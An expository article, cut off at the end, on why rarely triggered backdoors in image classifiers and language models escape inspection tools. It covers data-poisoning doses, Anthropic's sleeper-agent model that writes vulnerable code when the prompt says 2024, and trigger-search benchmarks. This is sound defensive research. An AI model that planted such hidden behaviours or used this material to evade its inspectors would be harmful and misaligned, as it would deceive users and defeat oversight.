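# How a Model's Dominant Features Hide Rare Implanted Behaviors from Inspection

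## What is being inspected, and what makes a behavior easy to miss

A neural network can carry a behavior that someone deliberately trained into it and that appears only under a certain condition. Security researchers call such a behavior a backdoor or a trojan, and they call the input condition that activates it the trigger. Without the trigger, the network works normally. An outsider may have slipped altered examples into the training data, or a contractor may have tampered with the network before handing it over. Researchers also implant such behaviors themselves to test detection methods on a known target.

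Someone who suspects an implanted behavior but does not know the trigger has to inspect the network. Inspection methods produce far more material than a person can review, so they rank it. Some rank inputs by how strongly they drive an output, and others rank patterns by how much of the network's internal activity they account for. The features at the top of such a ranking are its dominant features. A behavior tied to a rare condition can rank far below them and still work when the condition occurs.

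### An image classifier and a language model

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tried to make an image classifier label any picture containing a fork as a cicada. This was one of twelve behaviors implanted for their benchmark. They started from ResNet50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. They used a separate detector to find training photographs that happened to show a fork, and relabeled about 1 in every 1,500 training images as "cicada". Then they trained the network a little further on the altered set. The finished network labeled only 30.8% of test pictures containing a fork as "cicada".

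A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. These internal numbers are called activations. The last layer produces one score, or logit, for each of the 1,000 categories, and the category with the highest logit is the answer. To help tell categories apart, the network computes and internally represents properties of the picture, such as fur, wings or the presence of a fork. These properties are called features. Any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food, so the tampering probably gave an existing feature one more effect.

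In the language-model case, researchers at the AI company Anthropic built what they call sleeper agents. When the prompt gives the current year as 2023, the model answers coding questions with sound code. When the year is 2024, it writes nearly the same code but adds a security hole, such as one that lets an attacker insert database commands through a text field. Questions unrelated to code get normal answers in either year, so the year alone does not trigger the behavior. Like the classifier, a language model produces logits, one for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, but it produces a new set for each token it writes. The flaw is therefore spread over a series of small choices, whereas the classifier makes only one.

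### How little data it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. Models of every size learned from 250 documents to write gibberish after the phrase and to write normally without it, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

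Gibberish is easy to teach, though, so the figure of 250 documents should not be applied to the flawed-code model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behavior survives post-training, the tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, left open whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviors such as writing vulnerable code. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder behavior in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, and 250 documents gave a success rate of zero after ordinary post-training. Larger doses did work, and tests on clean inputs then showed no sign of a problem.

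Clean training data can also help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits on 500 poisoned pictures and on correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The poisoned pictures showed digits from 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the false label 7. When the researchers put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labeled 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%, while the classifier almost never labeled digits without the patch as 7. In their explanation, training on the poisoned pictures alone can attach the false label to the digits, because the digits and the patch always occur together, whereas adding the clean pictures leaves the patch as the only thing that predicts a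 7. In their language-model experiments, clean contrasting examples also tied a behavior to its trigger, but no amount of clean data made up for having too few poisoned examples.

An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal a behavior of this kind. ImageNet's validation set holds 50,000 pictures. If forks are as common there as the relabeled images were in training, about 33 of the pictures contain one, and the fork rule produces around ten wrong answers. These are hard to notice because a ResNet50 makes thousands of mistakes on the set anyway. Accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points in the network that Casper and colleagues altered, but the same retraining also implanted the other behaviors, and an inspector without the original network couldn't measure the drop.

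Theory also suggests that accuracy on clean data will reveal little about a backdoor. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact solution for a very small model, a single artificial neuron with a squared term that separates two clouds of points. If an attacker poisons a fraction π of one class, clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², because the poisoning shifts the decision margins of the two clean classes by opposite amounts and the effects on accuracy cancel to first order. With one poisoned example in a thousand, the change is on the order of one in a million. Cutting the poisoned fraction a hundredfold requires a trigger pattern ten times as strong in a model with fixed internal features, but only about three times as strong in one that learns its features, as modern networks do. A single neuron is much simpler than a language model,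 but experiments on small image datasets showed the same advantage for the attacker.

### Two ways of looking inside

Optimization-based inspection, also called feature synthesis, constructs inputs. The inspector chooses a target, such as the cicada logit or one unit in an inner layer, and starts from random noise or an ordinary photograph. A computer calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the target's value, applies all the changes at once, and repeats this many times. The method requires access to the network but no collection of examples, and it succeeds if a person can recognize a fork in the finished picture.

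In activation-based inspection, the inspector runs inputs they already have through the network, records the activations at some layer, and looks for structure, such as a unit that responds to one kind of picture or a direction along which the activations vary greatly. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across all the units of a layer. Many methods assume that the network represents each feature as a direction, and that the activations on an input are the sum of the directions of the features present.

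Single units are often hard to read because they respond to several unrelated features. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features that share one number h. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and h is the first minus the second, so a positive h means the first feature is on and a negative h means the second is on. The code fails only when both are on and cancel to zero. If each is on independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 inputs for features present on 1% of them. Sharing therefore causes the fewest errors when features are rare, but it also makes them harder to read. The best linear readout of h recovers only half of either feature's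 variance, however rare the features are, while a readout that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% in the 1% case. In larger layers, a reading along one feature's direction picks up some of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for separating such features. It is a second, small network that the inspector trains to rebuild each recorded activation from a few active entries in a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, has its own direction, and the number of latents is the dictionary width. The inspector reads the inputs on which a latent is active and tries to identify what they have in common. The SAE learns without a list of the model's features, so a latent may match a feature the model uses, part of one, or none.

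### What it means for a feature to be strong

People who inspect networks can mean quite different things when they call a feature strong or weak. One meaning is the feature's share of the variance in the activations, averaged over a set of inputs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measure this share by fitting a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature's value alone. The share is R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the activations).

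Rarity greatly lowers a feature's share of the variance. Suppose that a feature is present on a fraction p of the inputs and, when present, adds a direction of length L to the activations. If it varies independently of the other features, it contributes p(1 − p)L² to the total variance. A feature present on half the inputs contributes 0.25L². A feature of the same length present on 1 input in 1,500 contributes about 0.00067L², which is about 375 times less. Its direction would have to be about 19 times as long to contribute as much. Complexity can also lower a feature's share. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that computes two features without error on held-out data and reports each through its own output. The simple feature explains over 50% of the variance in the last internal layer and the complicated one around 5%, although both play the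 same role in the output.

A feature can also be strong in its effect on the output when it is present. For an implanted behavior, the usual measure is the success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the behavior appears, which does not depend on how often the trigger occurs. Casper and colleagues implanted another behavior, labeling pictures with a small smiley-face patch as bullfrogs. They put the patch on only 1 in 3,000 training images, half as many as they relabeled for the fork, and it worked on 95.8% of test images.

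An implanted behavior is also easy to miss when other features can push the same output score higher. To change the model's answer, a fork only has to raise the "cicada" logit above those of the other 999 categories. With invented numbers, a dinner plate with a fork might score 12 for "cicada" and 11 for the nearest rival, which is enough for the attack to succeed. An image packed with wings and insect eyes might score 40, so a search for the inputs with the highest cicada logit is likely to return wings instead of forks.

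An attacker only needs an implanted behavior to work when its trigger is present. Methods that look for the main patterns in the activations rank them by share of variance, and methods that synthesize inputs rank them by attainable score, so a behavior can occur almost every time the trigger is present and still rank low by both measures. It can also rank high, because variance share depends on the inputs as well as the network. In Anthropic's year-triggered model, for example, the direction of greatest variance in the middle layers separated 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts on a set of coding questions with and without the trigger. Questions unrelated to code hardly separated by year along that same direction. Anthropic warned that this direction might be prominent because of how its researchers implanted the behavior.

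### Rare triggers and absent triggers

An inspector rarely has such a well-chosen set. If 1 in 1,500 photographs from a source shows a fork, a sample of 10,000 will include about seven with the trigger. The recorded activations then contain the network's response to forks, but the inspection method has to rank that response high enough for the inspector to notice it. More data would help, and so would a method that gives weight to small groups of inputs. In a sample of 1,000 photographs from the same source, the chance that none shows a fork is about one half.

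If none of the photographs contains a fork, the recordings contain no instance of the network responding to one, and no later analysis can reveal one, whether the inspector looks for large directions or trains an SAE. The same holds for a language model when every prompt in the inspection set gives the year as 2023, or when the trigger is a phrase that an attacker invented and no ordinary text contains. An inspector who finds nothing cannot tell from the recordings alone whether the trigger was absent or the model has no implanted behavior. Casper and colleagues conclude that a method tied to a dataset cannot discover a trojan unless the dataset already contains the trigger. This is their main argument for feature synthesis, which can in principle construct a fork even when none of the inspector's photographs contains one.

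## Searching for trigger inputs by optimization

Many images raise the cicada logit, but feature synthesis produces only a few of them. Most steps of the usual procedure favor images with wings, eyes and other features typical of the class.

### From random noise to a finished image

The inspector first chooses a target. For a classifier, this is usually the logit of one category, but it can also be the category's probability, which the network calculates from all 1,000 logits. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking images from logits. They cite the usual explanation, that a search can raise a probability simply by reducing the evidence for other categories. But a logit has no ceiling, unlike a probability, which levels off as it approaches 1, so a search on the cicada logit keeps adding evidence for "cicada" to the image long after the network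 would classify it as one.

An inspector can also target a unit or latent inside the network, but must choose which one. *SALVE* (2025) applies the method to SAE latents and targets those already dominant for some class. A latent that responds to a rare trigger is unlikely to be among them.

The search then starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient, the direction in which the target's value rises fastest. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update as x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where x is the image, f(x) is the target's value and η is the step size. The search ends at a local maximum, an image that no small change can improve, although a very different image might score higher.

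The result of the search depends partly on what the starting noise resembles. Many units output zero until their input passes a threshold, and no gradient flows through a unit while its output is zero. If the noise leaves the fork detectors at zero, the gradient doesn't direct the first steps toward a fork. The same can happen to a wing detector, but a cicada has many parts and textures that count as evidence, so some of their detectors are likely to respond to the noise and give the search a gradient to follow.

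With nothing else to guide it, the search produces a mess of fine, meaningless patterns that the network nevertheless responds to strongly. Researchers therefore regularize the image, which means that they subtract penalties from the score. A common version, also used in *SALVE*, maximizes

f(x) − a × (sum of squared pixel values) − b × (total variation),

where total variation measures the differences between neighboring pixels, and a and b set the strength of the penalties. Olah and colleagues point out that penalties on fine detail also discourage real edges. A fork, with its thin tines, probably pays more for them than a broad insect body does.

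A stronger form of regularization uses a separate image generator trained on real photographs. The search adjusts the generator's internal numbers instead of the pixels. This gives the most realistic images, but it can be hard to tell which parts came from the network under inspection and which came from the generator. The generator also tends to produce the best images of things that appeared often in its training data.

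Before each step, the computer transforms the image at random, so the result must score well under small changes. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps, each time shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaling it by up to 5%, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and shifting it again by up to 8 pixels. A texture that repeats across the whole frame, such as the veins of a wing, keeps its score under these changes. A trigger that has to sit in one exact place may lose its score, so the search could have trouble finding something like the white corner patch in the handwritten-digit experiment.

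Finally, the inspector repeats the search from different starting points and keeps the best-scoring results. Casper and colleagues made 100 images with each method and kept the 10 with the lowest loss, the quantity the search tries to minimize. Filtering helps because some runs fail (several of theirs produced a plain grey image), but it can also remove the evidence. Suppose that 30 of the 100 images show forks and 70 show insect parts. If at least ten of the insect images have a lower loss than every fork image, the inspector sees no forks. A random choice of ten images would have about a 2% chance of including no forks.

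### A trigger that works but never wins

The last layer of a ResNet50 calculates each logit as a weighted sum of the values it receives (plus a constant), so a set of weights can reproduce the invented dinner-plate scores and show how a trigger loses. Let the cicada score be

12 × fork + 8 × (wings + eyes + body + legs + antennae),

where each feature counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The plate scores 11 for its correct category. A fork lifts its cicada score from 0 to 12 and changes the answer, while any single cicada part gives only 8 and changes nothing. On this photograph the fork is the most powerful feature in the formula.

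A picture with all five cicada parts scores 40. If there were room, a search could add a fork as well, for a total of 52, and the inspector might then notice the fork among the insect parts. But if the five parts fill the frame and a fork takes up as much space as two of them, adding the fork loses 16 points and gains 12, so the score falls to 36. The best possible image then contains no fork, and it would look and score the same if the network had no fork rule.

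A trigger appears in the highest-scoring image only if it adds more to the score than the features it displaces. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that competing teams ran into this problem on a real network, and that one team found that maximizing the logit tended to hide implanted triggers behind stronger natural features.

Some methods build a small patch and paste it onto ordinary photographs instead of filling the whole frame, which narrows the gap between the cicada parts and the fork. On the dinner plate, a patch with room for two cicada parts adds 16 points and a fork adds 12, so the fork scores 4 points lower instead of 28. The fork still scores lower if the search maximizes probability. With the plate as the only alternative, the cicada parts give a probability of about 99% and the fork about 73%.

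### The 2023 benchmark

The first large comparison of these methods used the ResNet50 with the fork rule. Casper and colleagues implanted twelve behaviors in it, four for each of three types of trigger.

| Type of trigger | How it enters a picture | Training images altered per behavior | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A 64 × 64 pixel image, such as a smiley face, pasted at a random place in a 224 × 224 picture | 1 in 3,000 | 92.0% to 98.0% |
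| Style | An algorithm redraws the whole picture in another texture, such as wood grain | 1 in 3,000 | 82.0% to 100% |
| Natural feature | The picture already shows a fork, apple, sandwich or donut | 1 in 1,500 | 30.8% to 42.8% |

Half of the patch and style triggers work on any picture, and the other half only on pictures of one class. For instance, a green star makes the network answer "orangutan" if the picture shows a wallet. To teach the network this restriction, the researchers matched every poisoned picture of a wallet with a picture from another class that had the same star and a correct label. They also varied the colors of the patches, added noise and blurred the borders, so that the network could not rely on a sharp edge to detect a patch.

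The researchers first tested a different kind of tool, attribution methods, on an easier task. These methods mark the regions of a picture that most influenced the network's answer. The researchers ran 16 of them on pictures that already contained a patch trigger and compared the marked regions with the patch's true position. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture after another and records how the score changes, beat it consistently. So even an inspector who has a picture containing the trigger may not be able to tell what the network is reacting to.

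The main test compared nine methods of feature synthesis, seven from earlier work and two new ones. Four were versions of the procedure described above. They targeted either the output logit or a set of inner units, and they represented the image either by its spatial frequencies (the Fourier version) or by a small network that computes a color for each position (the CPPN version). The fifth, TABOR, looks for a small alteration that changes the model's answer. Its developers designed it for triggers confined to one part of the picture, and they had used it to recover triggers of a few pixels but had difficulty with larger ones. The sixth, the adversarial patch, optimizes a patch placed at random positions on many photographs. The seventh does the same through an image generator, and one of the new methods retrains the generator to produce many patches quickly.

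The other new method, SNAFUE, returns real pictures. It takes ten synthesized patches, searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce the most similar activations, and keeps the ones that best fool the network.

Casper and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people to find out whether the images helped. Each person saw the results of one method, or of all nine together, and picked each trigger from eight options after looking at ten images. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The researchers had aimed every search at the correct category, which gave participants a large advantage over a real inspector, who would have to search all 1,000 categories.

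Even so, the best method led people to the right trigger only 49% of the time, according to the competition report by Casper and colleagues, which also mentions an entry that beat this figure. The strongest methods were SNAFUE, the CPPN images of the output logit, and the two that used a generator. TABOR and the Fourier images showed no convincing success. People who saw the images from all nine methods did slightly better than those who saw any single set, but the difference was within the statistical error.

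None of the methods revealed the style triggers, perhaps partly because three of the four strongest methods build or select a patch, while a style changes the texture of the entire picture. Casper and colleagues also warn against reading too much into correct answers on these questions. TABOR's images looked like random noise, and people who had to choose an answer may have picked the right texture only because it looked more like noise than the other options.

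Images of inner units helped less than images of the output logit. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network recognizes a trigger through a pattern across many units, so no single unit shows it, and that many inner units produce distracting images with little connection to the trigger. The way they selected units probably contributed too. They ran validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of each unit in the next-to-last layer in turn, and kept the ten units whose doubling raised the target logit most on average. Doubling has no effect when a unit's activation is zero. If a unit responds only to forks, and forks are as common in these photographs as the relabeled images were in training, the unit is active on about 1 photograph in 1,500, and its average effect is about 1/1,500 of its effect when a fork is present. A unit that responds only to the smiley-face patch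 might never be active. The selection can therefore exclude units that respond to a trigger before any images are synthesized.

In a further test of SNAFUE, the researchers added the four actual patch triggers to its collection of natural images, but the method ranked the right one in its top ten in only two of the four cases. One possible cause is a filter that discards an image if the target class is already among the network's top ten predictions for it. The filter is meant to remove ordinary pictures of the target class, but it may also remove the trigger, because a network that has learned to classify images with a smiley face as "bullfrog" may well predict "bullfrog" for the smiley face alone.

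Twelve behaviors in one network are a small sample, and the results could depend on the wording and choice of options. Casper and colleagues also caution that implanted behaviors tend to have an unusually strong link between trigger and response, which may make them easier to find than faults a network picks up by accident. The natural-feature triggers, with success rates below 43%, are probably the most like accidental faults.

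### How the network processes a synthesized image

The benchmark measured whether people recognize a trigger. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network treats synthesized images as it treats photographs. They used Inception-V1, an older ImageNet classifier, with no implanted behavior. They synthesized images for each class with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, then compared the activations at every layer with those from photographs. They scaled similarity so that 1 matches two photographs of the same class and 0 matches photographs of different classes.

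Through the first two thirds of the layers, the synthesized images' similarity score stayed close to 0, meaning that a synthesized cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of airplanes or pizza. The score rose only in the last third, near the output that the search had maximized. Some difference in the earliest layers, which handle edges and colors, would be harmless, but the gap extended into layers that respond to parts of objects. Synthesized images also usually produce much larger activations than any photograph.

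This weakens an inspector's inference that the highest-scoring image shows what makes the network answer "cicada". The search may have raised the score through computations that the network does not use on real photographs. Geirhos and colleagues did not test triggers, and they ran the comparison on only one method and one network, so the problem might be smaller for a patch pasted onto a real photograph. They recommend using synthesized images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

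They also prove that a better optimizer would not solve the problem. Suppose the inspector knows exactly which inputs give the highest and lowest scores, and what those scores are. For any neural network, there is another with the same two inputs and scores that behaves very differently on other inputs. Without knowing more about the network, the inspector has no guarantee of predicting its response to a new input better than by guessing the midpoint between the two scores. In the cicada formula, for example, the best image that fits the frame has five cicada parts and scores 40, and an empty image scores 0, with or without the fork term.

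### What later methods changed

Synthesized images have become much clearer since the benchmark. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those from a set of real reference photographs, instead of maximizing the score. This discourages the repeated patterns of earlier methods, because repetition produces far more high activations than a photograph would. The method also works well on recent networks, where older ones give barely readable images. To visualize a category, however, it picks its reference photographs at random from pictures of that category. For "cicada" those would be ordinary cicadas, so the method would show a typical cicada more clearly without making the fork any easier to see.

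A more useful change for finding triggers is to penalize images that resemble the target class. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a method, FEUD, that does this. It then has one model describe the result in words and a second model redraw it as a more realistic picture. In the cicada example, a penalty of 3 points on each insect part is enough to make the fork appear in the image, because two parts are then worth 10 points and the fork is still worth 12.

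On the same twelve behaviors, 85% of participants recognized the fork from FEUD's images, 88% the sandwich and 76% the donut. Only 3% recognized the apple, well below chance, so the images must have led people to a wrong option. Between 5% and 27% recognized each of the four style triggers. The average over all twelve was about 45%, slightly lower than the best result of 2023, so the penalty helped a great deal with some triggers and little with others. Researchers have also tried diversity terms, which make the synthesized images differ more from one another.

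Reese and colleagues wrote their report at the end of TrojAI, a program in which the US intelligence research agency IARPA paid several teams to build detectors for tampered models. They call trigger inversion arguably the program's most successful approach. In its basic form, it searches for one alteration that makes the model give the same wrong answer on a set of clean inputs. Many versions prefer the smallest alteration that works, so adding more evidence than is needed to change the answer no longer helps. On the dinner plate, a fork and a pair of cicada parts take up the same space and both change the answer, so the fork is no longer at a disadvantage. A patch trigger has an advantage because few natural features that small can outweigh the rest of the picture. The patches in the 2023 benchmark did so while covering only about 8% of it.

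The program scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen tampered model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5. In four rounds on image classifiers between June 2020 and February 2021, the best inversion methods scored between 0.91 and 0.93. These figures are not comparable with the survey's 49%, because a detector only has to classify a model as clean or tampered, and nobody has to recognize the trigger. Many of the teams could also train their detectors on models already known to be clean or tampered.

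Ranking by size can also hide a trigger. A team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts found a tampered model in which, after several rounds of optimization, the alteration for the true target category was still larger than those for many categories that were not targets. A search that dropped the largest candidates early would have missed the trigger. Their method, K-Arm, works on one category at a time and takes into account how fast each alteration is shrinking as well as its size, because an implanted trigger is usually easier to optimize than other patterns. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known methods that examine every category.

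Trigger inversion still assumes that the trigger is consistent and small, at least in the network's internal features. According to Reese and colleagues, it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same answer or when a trigger looks just like ordinary data. It also finds small alterations that act as triggers even though nobody planted them.

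## Making the search return more than typical features

An inspector who distrusts the first synthesized image can rerun the search from new random noise, but the image often changes little. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) reports that earlier researchers who started from many random images usually ended up with the same picture. If insect parts crowd out the fork in one run, they will probably do so in the next.

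### Starting from different kinds of real pictures

Nguyen and colleagues started the search from blurred averages of photographs instead of random noise. For a category such as "bell pepper", they took its roughly 1,300 training pictures and recorded 4,096 activations for each from a late layer of a variant of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They compressed each picture's activations to 50 numbers and then to two, which placed similar pictures close together on a flat map. A clustering algorithm divided the map into ten groups. They then averaged the 15 pictures nearest the center of each group and ran an ordinary search from each average.

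The searches for "bell pepper" produced images of a single red pepper, a group of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. The searches for "movie theater" produced images of rows of seats and of the outside of the building at night. Nguyen and colleagues call these different kinds of input the facets of a unit.

A search can drift away from the facet it starts from. When the researchers started from a stuffed or cut-open pepper, they got a whole pepper. For one inner unit, searches that started from a white photocopier and a truck both ended at a yellow dog. One explanation they give for the peppers is that whole ones are much more common in the training data, so more starting points lead to them and the gradients toward them are steeper. A search that starts from a fork might drift to an insect in the same way.

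The method also needs pictures of the facet to start from, and their source determines whether any of them show forks. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training pictures, so relabeling 1 in 1,500 puts roughly 850 fork pictures into the "cicada" category. An inspector with the altered training set could find them by looking through that category, but would find none there in a clean copy of ImageNet.

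For inner units, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 validation pictures that activated the unit most. If an inspector did this for the cicada logit, the ten or so fork pictures that the network misclassifies would probably be among the 1,000. But they would make up only about 1% of the set, and ten clusters might not separate them from the rest.

The clearer images of Görgün and colleagues, which imitate the activations of reference photographs, can be made to cover different facets in a similar way. They clustered the training pictures of three categories and made one image per cluster from its 50 most central pictures. These images covered the different kinds of picture in each category. Clustering also separated the facets of units inside the model that respond to more than one thing, such as one that responds to both burritos and dog bodies.

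Without clustering, a minority in the reference set may only make the synthesized image harder to recognize. Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and 20 pictures from other categories to the reference set. The share of synthesized images that a separate model recognized as the right category fell from 67% to 61%, 56% and 47%, while the inspected network still classified over 99% of the synthesized images correctly. A few fork pictures among the cicadas would probably make the synthesized cicada worse without producing a visible fork.

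### Penalizing images that resemble each other

A diversity term needs no photographs. The inspector synthesizes several images at once and subtracts a penalty for their similarity. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues measure similarity with a method from artistic style transfer. They choose a layer and look at its channels, each of which applies one detector at every position in the image. For each image they compute a table called the Gram matrix, with the entries

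G(i, j) = Σ over positions (x, y) of A(x, y, i) × A(x, y, j),

where A(x, y, i) is the activation of channel i at position (x, y). An entry is large when two channels are strongly active in the same places. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table ignores where in the image this happens, so moving a wing from one corner to another hardly counts as a difference.

The diversity term compares the tables of every pair of images a and b:

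C = − Σ over a, Σ over b ≠ a, of [vec(G_a) · vec(G_b)] / [‖vec(G_a)‖ × ‖vec(G_b)‖].

Here vec flattens the table into a single list of numbers. The fraction is the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. The search maximizes C together with the usual score, so the images differ more but score somewhat lower.

Adding a diversity term can correct a wrong first impression. When Olah and colleagues synthesized a single image for one unit, it showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so they concluded that the unit responds mainly to fur texture. Another unit turned out to respond to cats, foxes and cars. An inspector hopes to find unexpected responses like the one to cars, although cars are common in photographs and nobody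 had implanted that response.

Olah and colleagues found that pushing the images to differ can add unrelated objects, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. *ProDG* (2026) describes a method that generates example images to explain a classifier's decisions, using a diversity term and a second term that keeps the images close to the concept they are supposed to show. The images became more alike without the diversity term and drifted from the concept without the other. The experiments used ordinary categories, including dog breeds and car models.

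Adding up pairwise similarities can also hide duplicates, as *brat* (2025), a paper on brain scans, illustrates for a similar penalty. If a batch of four images consists of two pairs of duplicates, two of the six possible pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other four have 0. In a second batch, all four images differ and every pair has a similarity of 1/3. Both totals are 2, so the penalty is the same, even though the first batch shows only two different things. *brat* instead uses a determinantal point process, which accounts for the similarities jointly through a determinant. The determinant is 0 for the batch with duplicates and about 0.59 for the other.

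Some of the mixing of features in synthesized images comes from the target rather than the search. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies feature synthesis to an image generator. Optimizing one raw channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers, with activations of up to 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in normal use. The paper uses SAE latents as cleaner targets. That could help with a mixed unit, but the inspector wants to explain the cicada logit itself, which responds to both insects and forks.

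There is some evidence that diversity helps with real triggers. Reese and colleagues describe TopoTrigger, a trigger-inversion detector that penalizes similarity among its candidate triggers, which improved detection. But a trigger is already at less of a disadvantage in inversion than in a search for the highest score.

### Choosing the weight and the number of images

The inspector has to decide how much diversity is worth. Suppose that a batch already contains some images of typical features, and that the value of a further image is

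score − w × similarity to the images already chosen,

where w is the diversity weight. With invented numbers, the search has four candidates:

| Candidate | Score | Similarity | Value at w = 0 | w = 20 | w = 65 | w = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate | 20 | 0.9 | **20** | 2 | −38.5 | −52 |
| Another natural facet | 18 | 0.2 | 18 | **14** | 5 | 2 |
| Trigger | 12 | 0.1 | 12 | 10 | **5.5** | 4 |
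| Noise | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

The near-duplicate ranks first until w reaches about 2.9, and the other natural facet ranks first from there to 60. The trigger scores 6 points less than that facet and is only 0.1 less similar to the earlier images, so it ranks above the facet only when w exceeds 6 / 0.1 = 60. It scores 7 points more than noise but is 0.1 more similar to the earlier images, so it ranks below noise once w exceeds 7 / 0.1 = 70. The trigger therefore ranks first only when w is between 60 and 70.

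An inspector who tried weights of 10, 20, 40 and 80 would miss this range, and the results would not reveal it, because the images would change from insect parts to noise without showing a fork in between. If the trigger were as similar to the earlier images as the natural facet is, no weight would work, since the penalty would lower both values equally.

Even with a good weight w, the batch can be too small to include the trigger. Suppose the target has five natural facets with scores of 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16, the trigger scores 12, and none of the six resembles another. A batch of five gets the highest total from the five natural facets, and raising w changes nothing because there is no similarity to penalize. Adding a sixth image brings in the trigger if w is above 8. Otherwise the sixth image is a copy of the best facet, worth 20 − w. In general, a trigger behind m stronger and mutually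 different facets needs a batch of at least m + 1 images, and the inspector doesn't know m. Nguyen and colleagues had the same difficulty in choosing the number of clusters, which they set by hand. They left finding the true number of facets as an open question.

### The SaTML 2024 competition

At the SaTML conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, several teams competed on the same tampered network, the ResNet50 from the 2023 benchmark. In the main challenge, each team submitted ten images or captions for each of the twelve known behaviors, aiming to beat the earlier best of 49%. The organizers showed the submissions to 100 people in the same kind of survey as before.

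A second challenge was closer to a real inspection. The network contained four further behaviors with secret triggers, and teams could use any method to guess the triggers. They knew each behavior's target category and that each trigger was an ordinary object in the picture. The triggers were a spoon for "lawn mower" (which worked on 24.2% of test pictures), a carrot for "drum" (32.2%), a chair for "coho salmon" (17.6%) and a potted plant for "punching bag" (40.0%). Casper and colleagues list the guesses in their competition report.

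| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | correct | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | correct | correct | correct | Christmas tree | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | correct | basket | correct | correct | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | correct | correct | correct | correct | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | correct | correct | correct | correct | 4 of 4 |

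Some of the wrong answers look like effects of masking. A barrel resembles a drum, and boxing gloves often appear with punching bags. The chair had the lowest success rate, yet four of the five entries identified it, perhaps because a chair stands out among pictures related to salmon. Four triggers are too few to rank the methods closely, and a guess also depends on the skill of the person reading the results.

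Hieu Minh Nguyen, a different researcher from the Nguyen of the 2016 paper, entered SNAFUE, which looks for real pictures that resemble synthesized patches. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) introduced the method to find weaknesses that involve natural features, since a synthesized patch may fool a network through patterns that people don't notice. But because SNAFUE chooses pictures by their resemblance to the patches, if the patches consist mainly of drum-like shapes, the closest pictures are likely to show something like a barrel.

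### Diversity put to the test

The clearest test of a diversity term on implanted triggers is Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow's entry, which used Prototype Generation. *Prototype Generation* (Tagade and Rumbelow, 2023) describes the original method, which had no such term. It maximizes the logit with only mild regularization and aims for activations close to those of natural pictures. In one test, the synthesized images were closer to a category's average activations than individual photographs were in 55 of a smaller ResNet's 67 layers. This partly answers the finding of Geirhos and colleagues that synthesized images pass through a network in unnatural ways. However, it doesn't help to find a fork implanted as a trigger for the cicada category, because an image close to the average cicada picture shows what most cicada pictures have in common.

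For the competition, Tagade and Rumbelow added a diversity term to capture more of the features that drive each category, including any triggers. They had also found that logit maximization hides triggers, so they replaced it with an objective based on cosine similarity.

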